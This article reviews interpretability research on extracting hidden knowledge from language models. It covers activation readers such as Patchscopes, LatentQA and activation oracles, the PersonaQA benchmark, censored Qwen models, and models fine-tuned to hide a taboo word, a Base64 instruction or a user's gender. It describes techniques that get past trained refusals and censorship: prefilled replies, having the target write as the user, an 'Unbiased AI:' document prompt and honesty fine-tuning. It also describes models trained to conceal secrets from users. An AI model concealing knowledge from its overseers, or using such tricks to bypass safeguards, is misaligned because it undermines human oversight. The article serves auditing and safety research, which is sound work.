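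$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If 32 attempts were independent, the chance of at least one correct answer would be more than a quarter for a guess that is right 1 percent of the time, and 97 percent for a guess that is right 10 percent of the time. Real attempts resemble one another, so repetition raises the success rate by less than this. The increase should be largest where few answers are plausible, and Patchscopes does best on athletes' sports, where a handful of answers cover most cases.

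Li and colleagues tested this on invented people whose attributes they had shuffled, so that a name gave no clue to the person's favourite sport or board game. Patchscopes scored 0.24 on sports and 0.27 on games, while a text-only model with a single try scored 0.03 and 0.00. With as many tries as Patchscopes, the text-only model scored 0.19 on both, so repeated guessing accounted for most of Patchscopes' apparent advantage.

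Patchscopes lost to the text-only model on the six fact tasks despite its extra tries, which strengthens the evidence against it. Other choices in the test put it at a disadvantage. It gets one token's activation, while the text-only model gets the whole fragment, and its score is averaged over 15 source layers, though an auditor might use only the best one. Its results are also unstable. When Li and colleagues reran the Llama test with the jobs in sequence instead of in parallel on separate processors, its average rose from 0.38 to 0.49, and its sports score rose from 0.73 to 0.86, above the text-only model's 0.76. They attribute the change to non-determinism. Such a large difference between runs of the same method leaves the size of Patchscopes' deficit uncertain, though 0.49 is still well below the text-only model's 0.64.

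### Rebuilding the text from the activations

The text-only baseline shows that the text is enough to answer most of these questions, but not that a verbalizer, which never sees the text, could answer them the same way. Li and colleagues tested this with text inversion, in which a model called the inverter rebuilds the text from layer 15 activations. The inverter had not been trained on the fact fragments, and the answers from its output were subject to the same 20-token rule.

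The text rebuilt from the activations of all tokens, which the LatentQA reader also gets, was almost identical to the original. BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share, was above 95 out of 100 for both models. The results for Llama compare two models that answered from the rebuilt text: an ordinary chat model and one trained on the LatentQA questions in text form.

| Task | LatentQA reader | Rebuilt text, chat model | Rebuilt text, trained model | Original text, chat model |
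|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Dish | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Position | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Sport | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| Product | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Constellation | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

On every task, the chat model scored within a point of its original-text result when given the rebuilt text. With the rebuilt text, it scored significantly lower than the LatentQA reader on positions and sports, the same two tasks on which the reader had beaten the chat model given the original text. Inversion is therefore nearly equivalent to the text-only baseline when all tokens are available. It also shows that one trained model can recover the text from a middle layer, on fragments unlike its training passages. An inverter for layer 7 led to the same average score.

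The trained model's results are harder to reconcile with the argument that untrained chat models lose points because they ramble. If that were the reason, practice at short answers should have helped, but the trained model did worse than the untrained one on five of six tasks for Llama and on all six for Ministral. On athletes' sports it scored barely half as much. One possible reason is that the LatentQA questions mostly concern how an assistant will behave, so training on them in text form may make a model worse at plain factual questions. The LatentQA reader scores 10 points higher than this trained text reader on Llama and about 1 point higher on Ministral. The untrained model is the fairer baseline here, though, because training made the text reader worse.

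Much less text can be recovered from a single activation, which is all that Patchscopes gets. The best inverter, based on the small Google model T5-Base, reached a BLEU score of 13 on Llama and 4 on Ministral. It tended to keep the sentence structure but get the names wrong. For example, it rebuilt "Is the sister of Percy Snow and Eric Snow" as "is the sister of Michael Swan and Joe Swan". Even so, answers from the rebuilt text matched Patchscopes on half of the tasks for Llama and usually reached more than half of its score on the others. The results for Ministral, with an ordinary chat model answering from T5-Base's reconstructions, are below.

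| Task | Patchscopes, one try per layer | Patchscopes, one try | Rebuilt text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Dish | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Position | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Sport | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Product | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Constellation | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Average | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.22 |

Inversion scored lower than the full Patchscopes procedure on positions, sports, products and constellations. It scored higher on every task than a version of Patchscopes that takes one activation from layer 15 and inserts it at one layer. That version is the closer match, since the inverter also works from one activation at layer 15 and leads to one answer. The drop from 0.27 to 0.09 between the two Patchscopes versions gives a rough idea of how much the extra tries help on real facts, although the versions also use different source layers.

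The garbled names make these scores harder to interpret. If the rebuilt text names the wrong athlete and the model still answers correctly, it can't have got the answer from the athlete's name. It may have worked from the general topic or guessed a common sport. Li and colleagues notice the mismatch and suggest that verbalizers may not rely on the key words either. A baseline that always gives the most common answer would help separate these possibilities, but their comparison does not include one.

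A successful inverter also does not prove that a verbalizer works in the same way, because the inverter was trained on millions of passages solely to recover text, unlike the LatentQA reader. But some of the reader's own answers show that it picks up the wording of the input. When the target had read a fragment about a battalion in Vietnam, the reader began its answer with "The country of origin for the battalion that conceded Pho Lai to the VPA", which repeats the fragment almost word for word. Asked where paella comes from, it answered "the Balearic Islands", a place named in the input fragment, when the correct answer was Spain. Pan and colleagues worried that a decoder would "cheat" in a similar way, by reading the words of the control prompt from the activations at those words, so they withheld those activations in part of the training data. The fact tasks have no such safeguard, because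 the reader receives the activations of the words that name the subject.

### What the readers had beaten before

Unlike Li and colleagues' study, the original Patchscopes paper by Ghandeharioun and colleagues aimed to test whether an attribute can be recovered from one activation cut off from its context. It used GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, and kept only the questions for which GPT-J's continuation of a plain prompt contained the answer within 20 tokens. Asking GPT-J with that prompt would therefore have scored 100 percent, so no activation reader could have scored higher.

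The only baseline for Patchscopes on these questions was a linear probe. Patchscopes did significantly better than the probe on six of twelve tasks and significantly worse on one. The probe was at a disadvantage, since half of the tasks had fewer than 40 examples for training and testing it, and it could only output answers that appeared in its training data. It also gave one answer per question, while Patchscopes got an attempt at every layer. The result shows that Patchscopes can extract facts from a model where a probe with little data fails, but it gives no reason to prefer Patchscopes to asking the model the question directly.

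Pan and colleagues compared their LatentQA reader with Patchscopes and with the same probe. On the six tasks, the reader averaged 0.70, the probe 0.38 and Patchscopes 0.32. They took the probe's scores from the Patchscopes paper, so those scores are for GPT-J, while the other two methods read Llama. They too ran no text-only baseline on the fact questions. Their average for the reader is 6 points higher than both the average Li and colleagues obtained with the same code and the text-only score on Llama. The two teams may not have used exactly the same questions, so this gap does not establish that the reader beats the text-only baseline, but it is another reason not to treat the tie as exact.

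Pan and colleagues did include a text baseline in another experiment. They gave the target model a hidden instruction to play a famous person, and their activation reader had to identify the person from activations over the user's messages. GPT-4 had to do the same from the text of the user's messages and the model's replies, without the hidden instruction. The activation reader scored 2.7 points higher than GPT-4 when the 25 candidates were a mixed group and 18.7 points higher when all were scientists. In one dialogue, the replies hinted at a codebreaker, which fits both Alan Turing and Claude Shannon, and only the activation reader correctly identified Shannon.

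This is a fairer test than the fact questions because the visible text leaves out an instruction that the target model had read, so someone who sees only the dialogue learns more from the activations. But activations over the user's messages can carry traces of that instruction, and a reader could succeed by recovering part of it. The result therefore does not show that the reader found anything the target model had inferred. Karvonen and colleagues later complained more generally that researchers had tested LatentQA readers too narrowly, with few practical tasks that allowed a comparison with other methods.

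### A fault in the benchmark

In the first version of their paper, in 2025, Li and colleagues suggested, based on the inversion results, that verbalizers may not convey privileged knowledge. In the revision, they say only that some of the tasks may measure how well activations encode the input. The evidence supports this narrower claim, because high scores on questions that the text answers are not evidence of privileged information.

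The evidence also does not show that the readers used only the text. The averages could be equal whether a reader finds the fact already retrieved in the activations or rebuilds the question and answers it from scratch. LatentQA's lead on athletes may be a sign that it finds the retrieved fact, although differences in training or phrasing could also produce that lead. The study covers two models of about 8 billion parameters, and Li and colleagues leave open whether larger models would behave differently. They also say that verbalization may still yield useful insights.

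A question can distinguish the two kinds of reader only if the text and the target model point to different answers. Li and colleagues propose collecting inputs to which two models respond differently and checking whether one model changes its answer when it receives the other's activations. They apply the same idea in PersonaQA, their dataset of invented people, by training the target on facts that the verbalizer has never seen.

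## When guesses or the reader's own knowledge supply the answer

A copy of the target model could answer the older fact questions from the text about as well as the readers did from activations. PersonaQA is meant to prevent this. Li and colleagues invented a set of people and gave each one a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They then fine-tuned a target model on generated biographies and interviews that mention these traits. Neither the activation reader nor the text-only model saw these texts. When the target reads a prompt that contains only a person's name, the traits are in its weights but not in the prompt, so a correct answer ought to have come through the activations.

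It could still be a guess, because names carry hints. The dataset comes in three versions to measure how much the hints are worth.

### Three versions of the same test

In the first version, the traits fit the name. Ahmed Hassan, an example from a later reconstruction of the dataset, comes from Egypt and likes koshari and backgammon. Anyone can guess Egypt from his name alone. The second version keeps the names but shuffles each trait among the people, so that Ahmed Hassan now comes from Italy and plays Scrabble. Guessing from the name now gives the wrong answer, but the target has learned the right one. In the third version, the traits are invented, so nobody could guess them from general knowledge.

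A reader that retrieves what the target has learned should do about equally well on all three, while a reader that guesses from the name should do well only on the first. The table gives the share of correct answers for the LatentQA reader and for a text-only model. All the models started from Llama-3.1-8B.

| Trait | Fits the name: text | Fits the name: LatentQA | Shuffled: text | Shuffled: LatentQA | Invented: both |
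|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Food | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Drink | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Music genre | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Sport | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Board game | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The LatentQA reader scores 0.72 on countries that fit the name, and the text-only model scores 0.36, a difference Li and colleagues mark as statistically significant. With shuffled countries, the scores fall to 0.03 and 0.02, so the reader's lead shrinks from 36 points to 1. Shuffling should hardly have mattered if the reader had been retrieving the country from what the target had learned, so nearly all of the 0.72 must have depended on the name. The 36-point lead on its own is therefore not good evidence that the reader gets something from the activations.

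Li and colleagues attribute the reader's large lead over a text-only model, which had the same name to guess from, to the reader's practice at short answers. A significant lead over a text-only baseline can therefore come entirely from the form of the answers. PersonaQA exposes this only because, in its shuffled version, the answer guessed from the name differs from the learned fact.

Li and colleagues ran a further check that supports this reading. They took the reader's answers from the activations of the model trained on shuffled traits and also scored them against the original, unshuffled traits. The answers scored higher against the original traits. In effect, the reader tended to answer that Ahmed Hassan was Egyptian, although the model under study had learned that he was Italian.

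Patchscopes follows a similar course, apart from the scores on shuffled sports and board games that its many tries per question mostly explain.

The zeros for invented traits are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues tested the target and confirmed that it had learned these traits, so they were there to find. But to score a point, the reader has to write out a made-up word it has never seen. A reader that correctly detected "some unfamiliar country" would still get zero. The shuffled version is the better test because its answers are ordinary words.

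The choice of layers may also have lowered the readers' scores. Each score is an average over the first 15 of the model's 32 layers, but the advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found on factual questions grew in the later layers. If Llama retrieves a person's traits in its later layers, much of this average comes from layers where the traits have not yet appeared.

### Teaching the reader the answers

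Li and colleagues next varied which models had learned the traits. They made a larger invented dataset, with 200 people but at most ten possible values for each trait, and fine-tuned the reader on it before the usual LatentQA training. In one test, both the target and the reader had learned the traits. In the reverse test, the target was an ordinary Llama, and only the reader had learned them.

They also trained a linear probe on activations from a target that had learned the traits. They trained the probe on 160 people and tested how well it predicted the traits of the remaining 40. The first column below repeats the result from the smaller invented dataset, where only the target had learned the traits.

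| Trait | LatentQA: only the target taught | LatentQA: both taught | LatentQA: only the reader taught | Linear probe: target taught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Food | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Drink | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Music genre | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Sport | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Board game | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

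In the reverse test, the target had learned nothing about these people, so a reader that reported only what the target had learned would have scored zero. The LatentQA reader averaged 0.27, slightly more than when the target had learned about them. Patchscopes shows the same pattern, scoring 0.37 when only the reader had learned the traits and 0.35 when both had. Whether the target had learned the answers made no visible difference to the score, although the two tests may not have used exactly the same questions.

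The reader can do this by getting the name from the activations and supplying the rest from its own knowledge. Part of the score probably comes from guessing alone. Each trait has at most ten values, so a random pick is right at least 10 percent of the time, and a reader trained on the dataset can limit its guesses to those values. In both cases the answer comes from the reader, and an auditor who took it at face value would conclude that the target had learned something it was never taught.

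The linear probe avoids this problem because it has no outside knowledge and was not trained on the people it is tested on. It can succeed only if the activations encode a trait similarly across people. Li and colleagues conclude that what the probe finds is more likely to come from the activations. How much it finds is uncertain. An average of 0.25 is well above 0.10, but some values may be more common than others, and the comparison does not include a score for always choosing the most common one. There are also only 40 test people, so if the answers for a given person tend to be right or wrong together, each figure in that column has a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way.

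### The reply from activation oracles

Li and colleagues tested readers that were either untrained or trained on LatentQA alone. Karvonen and colleagues responded in December 2025 with results for activation oracles, which are trained on a much wider mixture of data. The original dataset was not yet public, so they built their own from the published description and used only the shuffled version. Their dataset covers 100 people, with 500 short texts about each.

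They fine-tuned three open models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.3 70B) and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. The target's prompt is "My name is" followed by the person's name. The oracle gets the activations from that whole prompt, along with a question such as "What is this person's favorite food?" The oracle was never given these people's traits, so it can't recall them, and the shuffling prevents it from inferring them from the name.

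On the open models, accuracy rose from about 5 percent for an untrained reader to about 14 percent for the full oracle. On Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy was 35 percent. The wider training does not explain this higher figure, because every training mixture did about equally well on Haiku. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have absorbed the facts differently, or that differences in how they trained its oracle may be responsible. They conclude that oracles extract some signal that exists only in the target model's weights.

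That is probably right, and it goes further than anything Li and colleagues saw. But the two sets of numbers are not directly comparable, because the people and models differ and the rebuilt test accepts common synonyms, such as "hockey" for "ice hockey".

The target models answer more than 80 percent of the same kind of question correctly when asked directly. An auditor who can talk to the model would therefore get only a fraction of that information from the oracle, and none of it is privileged. The result shows that an oracle can recover information that is not in the text, but not that it can recover information the target would not give when asked.

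Karvonen and colleagues give two reasons not to judge the 14 percent too harshly. The best possible score is unknown. Often only three to five people in their dataset share a given value, which is too few to train a linear probe, and a probe by Li and colleagues reached only 25 percent on a related dataset. That 25 percent is a weak guide to the best possible score, because a probe has to learn from scratch what each value looks like in the activations, whereas an oracle starts as a language model that already encodes what Scrabble is.

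Their other reason is that the targets' knowledge is brittle. The same models that get over 80 percent on open questions get only about 55 percent, close to chance, on yes/no questions such as whether a person's favourite sport is hockey. The activations may therefore not firmly represent the facts. The Llama and Qwen oracles even do better on these yes/no questions than the models they read, but yes/no questions are a poor test here because an auditor would ask the open question.

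There may be a simpler reason for the low scores. In the black-box test, the target is given the question and can retrieve the answer. In the oracle test, only the oracle is given the question. The target has processed a name, but nothing in its prompt requires that person's favourite board game, so the game may be in the weights without being in the activations in a usable form. A forum post, *Trained steering vectors may work as activation oracles*, gives some evidence that the prompt matters. It replaces the oracle's usual fine-tuning, which trains some 175 million parameters, with one learned vector for each insertion point in the network, about 295,000 parameters in total. This oracle scored 6.8 percent on open questions about the rebuilt dataset, and 11.5 percent when the activations came from what the post calls a primed prompt. An oracle might do better still with activations taken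 while the target is answering the question, but the auditor could then read the answer in the target's output.

Some of the 14 percent may come from guessing. Shuffling breaks the link between names and traits but doesn't change how often each trait value occurs, so an oracle that gave every person the most popular sport would still be right as often as that sport occurs. A constant guess gets 3 to 5 percent on traits whose values are each shared by three to five people out of 100, and it could get considerably more on sports. Karvonen and colleagues compare their oracles with an untrained model and with Patchscopes, but neither comparison shows how much is guessing, because a trained oracle may simply be better at producing a plausible guess in the right format.

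Running an oracle without activations would show how well it can guess, and the forum post reports such a run for the yes/no questions. The oracle that Karvonen and colleagues released for Qwen3-8B still got 60 percent right, where chance should be 50, while the stripped-down oracle fell to chance. The 60 percent may be unreliable, because the post also reports a suspected bug in the yes/no test that would make the items with the answer "No" vary between runs. If the oracle does beat chance without activations, one explanation is that popular traits are more often the correct ones, so "yes" is a good guess for football but not for curling. No comparable run exists for the open questions, on which the main claim rests.

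### Facts that the reader and the target share

In PersonaQA, the target has knowledge that the reader lacks. When the target has had no special training, a reader made from a copy of it usually has the same general knowledge, so the reader's answers may not come from the activations at all.

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda encountered this problem in *current activation oracles are hard to use*, when they tried the released oracles on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. These models contain a good deal of information about subjects that are politically sensitive in China, but often refuse to discuss them or state falsehoods. The researchers hoped an oracle could read a model's activations during a censored reply and report the information the reply left out. They gave the target model three prompts, about the persecution of Falun Gong, the events at Tiananmen Square in 1989 and the detention camps for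 Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

The oracle distinguished sensitive topics from banal ones every time, which Jakkli and colleagues call a low bar. They then ran two baselines. In one, they gave an ordinary copy of Qwen the conversation transcript and asked it the same questions. In the other, they ran the oracle with no activations. The table shows how many answers detected censorship.

| Topic | Oracle with activations | Oracle without activations | Qwen with the transcript |
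|---|---|---|---|
| Falun Gong | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Tiananmen | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Uyghurs | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Total | 5 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 5 of 9 |

The copy of Qwen that saw only the transcript matched the oracle with activations overall, and it gave more detailed accounts of what the model was leaving out on Falun Gong and the Uyghurs. The oracle without activations did best. Nine answers are far too few to rank the three. If the oracle with activations lost to the one without on two questions and won on none, McNemar's test would give a $p$ of 0.5. Every topic in the table is also censored, so a reader that suspected censorship everywhere would get a full score. These answers are therefore no evidence that the oracle used its activations, though they also don't show that activations make an oracle worse.

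The same ambiguity would remain with a thousand questions and a perfect score. Let $Y$ be a fact that the target withholds, $X$ the text and question that the reader effectively has, and $K$ the reader's own knowledge. The most that the activations $h$ can add is the uncertainty that remains without them:

$$I(Y; h \mid X, K) \le H(Y \mid X, K)$$

For a shuffled PersonaQA trait, the right-hand side is large because the reader has no prior information about what Ahmed Hassan likes to play. For the events at Tiananmen, it is close to zero because an oracle built from Qwen learned about them from the same training data as the target. In that case, an oracle that ignores the activations is just as likely to answer correctly as one that reads them, so a correct answer doesn't show whether the oracle read them.

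Even when an auditor asks only whether the target is hiding something, the oracle can infer an answer from the topic. Knowledge of Chinese history alone doesn't settle that question, but anyone who knows how Chinese models behave would say that a Qwen model asked about Tiananmen is probably holding something back. The reverse test in PersonaQA shows that this is a practical worry, since the reader there described things that the target did not know. An oracle might likewise report concealment when reading a model that knew nothing about Tiananmen. One could test this by giving a censored and an uncensored version of Qwen identical prompts and replies, and checking whether the oracle's answers differ.

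The oracle may do well without activations because of how it was trained. It is a fine-tuned copy of a censored model, and its training consists largely of answering questions frankly, including questions about hidden instructions. Jakkli and colleagues suggest that this partly undoes the censorship. If so, the oracle is still of some use to an auditor, because it is made from Qwen and the facts it reveals are ones Qwen learned in training. But it reveals them because fine-tuning loosened the model's restrictions, and activations play no part in that.

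The oracle did well without activations, so the unfamiliar placeholders in that run don't undermine the result. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of the study, concludes that the oracle's own knowledge dominates on these topics.

Using a reader from another model family has not yet solved this problem. On the older fact questions, Li and colleagues trained a LatentQA reader built from Ministral on Llama's activations. It scored 0.00 on currencies and 0.20 on athletes' sports, far below the Llama reader on both. Ministral can name most of these currencies when given the text, so it presumably could not identify the country from the activations. Most models also share much of their public knowledge with models from other families. For example, Western models can answer questions about Tiananmen too. Li and colleagues suggest using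 facts that the target could have learned but that are too recent to be in the reader's training data.

Sharing weights also raises doubts about what an oracle adds for monitoring. Bauer and colleagues trained a model on the same questions as their oracle but gave it the preceding text instead of the activations. Like other text-only copies of a target, this model could compute much the same activations from the text, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They ran this comparison early in the project and consider it too uncertain to be strong evidence. If the result held on every task, they write, oracles would be no better than text for monitoring, but would still be useful for finding out what a particular activation contains or for auditing a model that differs from the reader. PersonaQA is an example of the last case, because no amount of training on questions would teach a text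 reader what the fine-tuned target had learned about Ahmed Hassan.

### Asking the censored models

Censored models are still a good place to compare ways of getting at hidden knowledge, provided that the method's own knowledge cannot be mistaken for the target's. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) used them this way in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. They argue that such models are useful because developers trained in the censorship for their own reasons, whereas a secret that researchers plant may be unusually easy to find.

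The testbed has 90 questions on 12 sensitive topics, with more than 1,500 facts that a good answer could mention. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini supplied the facts and another model checked them. The two main targets were Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. The study had two parts: trying to get truthful answers from these models, and trying to detect which of their answers were false.

Some of the best ways of getting the truth needed only control over the input. One gives the model a document to continue instead of a chat. In the document, a "Chinese AI" deflects a question, followed by a comment that a more objective system would have answered differently, and the text ends with "Unbiased AI:". Another puts 16 questions on unrelated subjects, each with a truthful answer, earlier in the prompt. Both also worked on much larger censored models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Writing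 the opening of the user's next message, which had worked well on models with planted secrets, made the answers less honest.

Fine-tuning on general examples of honesty that didn't mention China worked as well as the best prompts on the larger Qwen model and better than them on the smaller one. Over ten attempts per question, the unmodified smaller model revealed 26 percent of the facts, and the fine-tuned version revealed 73 percent. Even training on ordinary chat instructions made the answers more truthful, which fits the suggestion that training an oracle loosens censorship as a side effect. Because none of the methods used data on the censored topics, Casademunt and colleagues can argue that the facts came from the target model's own knowledge.

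Methods that work on activations did less well here. Adding a vector associated with honesty to the activations was not among the most effective techniques. Casademunt and colleagues also looked for hidden facts with a sparse autoencoder. They kept words related to China out of the feature descriptions, so that the tool would have to supply information rather than just point to texts about the topic. A few features seemed to add information, but most only reflected the words that had activated them, and the team found no evidence that the method helps. They did not include a verbalizer in the main comparison.

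The ranking depends partly on the choice of questions. The selection favoured questions that the models only sometimes answered truthfully over ones that they always refused. Casademunt and colleagues expect that removing the direction associated with refusal from the model's weights would have worked best on the questions that the models always refused. Researchers find that direction by comparing activations, so a different set of questions could have made internal methods look better.

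The two methods performed more similarly at detecting false answers. The black-box method shows the censored model one of its own answers as if another model had written it, and asks whether the answer is accurate. The internal method is a linear probe on the model's activations. To train it, the researchers ran the model on 306 pairs of identical statements, such as that the blue whale is the world's largest mammal, with one copy following an instruction to be accurate and the other an instruction to be inaccurate. The probe learned to tell the two cases apart.

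Asking the model came close to the accuracy of GPT-4.1-mini, which served as the upper bound. The probe did worse than asking on Qwen3-32B and about as well on the smaller model, even though the setup gave it some help. The team had tried ten wordings of the instruction and every layer, then picked the combination that did best on evaluation sets that included ten questions from the testbed. The probe's main advantage is that it needs no extra text from the model, whereas asking often produces a long reply.

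The way the question is asked also matters. When the researchers instead asked the model directly whether its last answer contained anything inaccurate, the larger model's "yes" answers were informative but included more false alarms. The smaller model answered "yes" more often after truthful answers than after false ones. An auditor who tried only this question on the smaller model would have concluded that the probe was far better than asking.

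GPT-4.1-mini has no access to Qwen's activations and still set the standard, because recognising a false statement about Tiananmen takes knowledge of Tiananmen. The reader's own knowledge ruined the oracle experiment, but this task requires it. A good score therefore shows that a method can spot falsehoods, not that it can tell a lie from an honest mistake. Telling them apart requires knowing what the target believed, and the activations might help with that. The probe was trained on statements about unrelated subjects and has no facts about China to draw on, so its success on censored answers suggests that the target represents them as false even while writing them.

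A method that doesn't use a language model to produce answers also avoids the problem of the reader's knowledge. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trains a base model, which has not yet learned to act as an assistant, to reproduce the finished assistant's activations on harmless prompts. It then looks for topics on which the two models still differ. For Qwen2.5, a group of prompts on topics sensitive in China showed the largest difference of any group. For a pair of Llama 2 models, the same group's difference was below the average for harmless prompts, so assistant training does not always produce this difference. The method identifies topics that a developer has treated specially, but not the facts that the model withholds about them. Such a model would ordinarily refuse or slant its answers on the same topics, so counting refusals by topic might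 produce much the same list.

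## Secret-keeping models: asking against reading activations

The censored Qwen models withhold facts that many other models know, so a reader can give a correct answer without getting it from the target. Planting a secret in the target makes this much less likely. In the October 2025 study *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński and colleagues planted three kinds of secret and had a small auditor model guess them from the output of activation readers or from a reply obtained by black-box elicitation. Asking worked better than reading activations on two of the three. Activation readers did better on the third, Taboo, although asking also succeeded there once the team had the model give its word in another language.

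### Three kinds of secret

| | Taboo word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 2 9B |
| Where the secret is | Weights | Prompt, in Base64 | Weights |
| Training examples that use the secret | 300 | 43,092 | 500 |
| Training examples that hide it | 150 | 5,000 | 225 |
| Auditor | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
| Guesses per trial | 1 | 5 | 1, from two options |

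The Taboo models play the same game as before, but this study has only three, for the words "gold", "moon" and "cloud". Their training data also includes examples of the model refusing when a user directly demands the word.

The gender model comes in a female and a male version. It is trained on first-person questions whose best answer depends on the user's gender. When a user asks how much iron to take each day, the female version learns to recommend 18 mg and the male version 8 mg. The users never state their gender, so the model has to infer it from the pattern of answers. Another 150 examples teach it to refuse when a user asks "What is my gender?" The team added 75 more because the model kept confusing questions about the user's gender with questions about its own.

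The third model receives an ordinary question and a style instruction, such as to answer as a telegram. The instruction is written in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The model learns to follow the instruction without revealing or decoding it for the user.

Before testing any elicitation method, Cywiński and colleagues checked that the models had learned their secrets. They asked the Taboo models to choose a word and give a hint about it, gave the gender models 400 two-option questions that depend on gender, and gave the third model 20 new instructions. All the trained models did far better than the original models and about as well as an original model with the secret in its prompt.

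The encoded instruction differs from the other two secrets because the text contains it in full, and anyone can decode Base64 with a free tool. Cywiński and colleagues chose Llama 3.1 8B as the auditor for this model because it can't decode Base64. Any advantage from reading activations here therefore comes from computation the auditor can't do, as in the example of factoring 8,051, and a slightly better text reader would remove that advantage. The researchers use the encoding to stand in for a trigger that looks harmless to an auditor but that the target has learned to act on.

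### What the auditor sees

The auditor is always a smaller model than the target, to imitate the situation of people who must check a model more capable than any they can use to check it. In each trial it gets one exchange (a user's message and the target's response) and a description of the kind of secret to look for. In the text-only baseline, the auditor gets nothing else. In the other conditions it also gets tokens or feature descriptions from the target's activations, or an additional response from the target. This design measures what activations add to the text, so a method that reads activations can show a benefit without replacing the text.

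The exchanges come from two sets of prompts. Standard prompts are ordinary messages: requests for a hint, general questions about pizza or birds, or everyday questions about posture and sleep. The responses can leak the secret, although the team chose questions for the gender model where gender rarely matters. Direct prompts are demands for the secret, often under some pretext. The target usually refuses, and the auditor learns nothing about the secret from a refusal.

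Each set for the Taboo and gender models has 1,000 exchanges, with ten responses to each of 100 prompts. The set for the encoded instruction has 1,600, with four responses to each pairing of 20 questions with 20 instructions. There are far fewer secrets than exchanges, and a thousand exchanges about three words are weak evidence of how a method would do on a fourth word.

The scores also measure different things. For Taboo and gender, the score is the share of correct guesses, and random guessing gets 50 percent on gender and close to zero on Taboo. For the encoded instruction, GPT-4 rates how similar each of the auditor's five guesses is to the true instruction, and only the best rating counts. The score is the average of these best ratings, so 90 percent does not mean the auditor worked out nine instructions in ten.

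### Ordinary chat

On standard prompts, output from the activation readers significantly improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. The readers were the logit lens, sparse autoencoders, and a method that lists the tokens whose input embeddings are closest in direction to an activation.

For Taboo, the researchers read layer 32 at the markers that open the assistant's turn. These markers come before the response, so their activations cannot contain the wording of the hints. Text inversion therefore does not explain the improvement. The auditor received the 100 tokens that the logit lens ranked highest. In one exchange with the "gold" model, "gold" ranked first, and the list also included words for gold in Spanish, Turkish and Chinese.

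Lists of tokens helped the auditor more than descriptions of autoencoder features did. Cywiński and colleagues attribute this to the kind of secret, since a description such as "references to valuable materials" is vaguer than the secret word itself. Results for the gender models were less clear. Their token lists mixed words for both genders, and on the male version the similarity method often ranked female words above male ones, which misled the auditor.

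The activations show the model decoding the encoded instruction. At the token that completed the encoding of "demonstrate", the similarity method listed that word and its variants. Between such tokens, it often listed words from the conversation, such as "pizza". The auditor was too weak to assemble an instruction from these lists in one step, so the team had it filter the tokens, guess a word for each position, discard words related to the conversation, and then write its five guesses.

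How much the readers add on standard prompts depends on how well the auditor can guess the word from the response. *Don't Say It!* (2026) tested Gemma 3 4B, the Taboo auditor, on descriptions from the same kind of game. The model needed five to ten guesses to approach the accuracy people reach with one. The shared test set had only ten words, but the gap is wide. Since the auditor in the October study had a single guess, a better guesser would probably have found the word from the hints more often, leaving less for the activations to add. A better guesser would make little difference on direct prompts, where the responses contain no hints.

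### The untuned model as a control

A list of 100 tokens might help an auditor for reasons unrelated to the secret, for instance by drawing attention to words connected with the conversation. Cywiński and colleagues therefore extracted the same kind of information from the original models, before fine-tuning, and gave it to the auditor. It did not help, and sometimes it made the guesses worse. The auditor was told that the tokens often contain the secret word and that it should rely on them when a response is uninformative, which may have contributed to this result. The only exception was the encoded instruction, where the original Llama's activations helped slightly because the model can already decode some Base64.

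The control shows that the useful signal comes from fine-tuning, but for Taboo this result was almost guaranteed. At the position the researchers chose, the original Gemma has processed only a request for a hint, so nothing would make it represent "gold" more than any other noun. A Taboo model trained on a different word would have been a stricter control, since it would share every effect of learning the game except the word. The control also doesn't test whether an auditor could have got the same information by asking the fine-tuned model.

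### Direct questions

Only the direct prompts allow a comparison with black-box elicitation. Writing the opening of the target's reply and having the target write the user's next message worked best. The auditor scored above 90 percent on the encoded instruction and on gender with these techniques. Having the target write as the user relies on the theory that training taught the model to keep secrets in the assistant's role but not in the user's.

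Activation readers did better than the exchange alone for all three models, but worse than asking for these two. The paper's explanation is that a model can refuse without recalling the secret, because it only has to recognise that someone wants it. The secret then appears in the activations during only a fraction of the refusals, and no reader can find it in the others, even though the model knows it.

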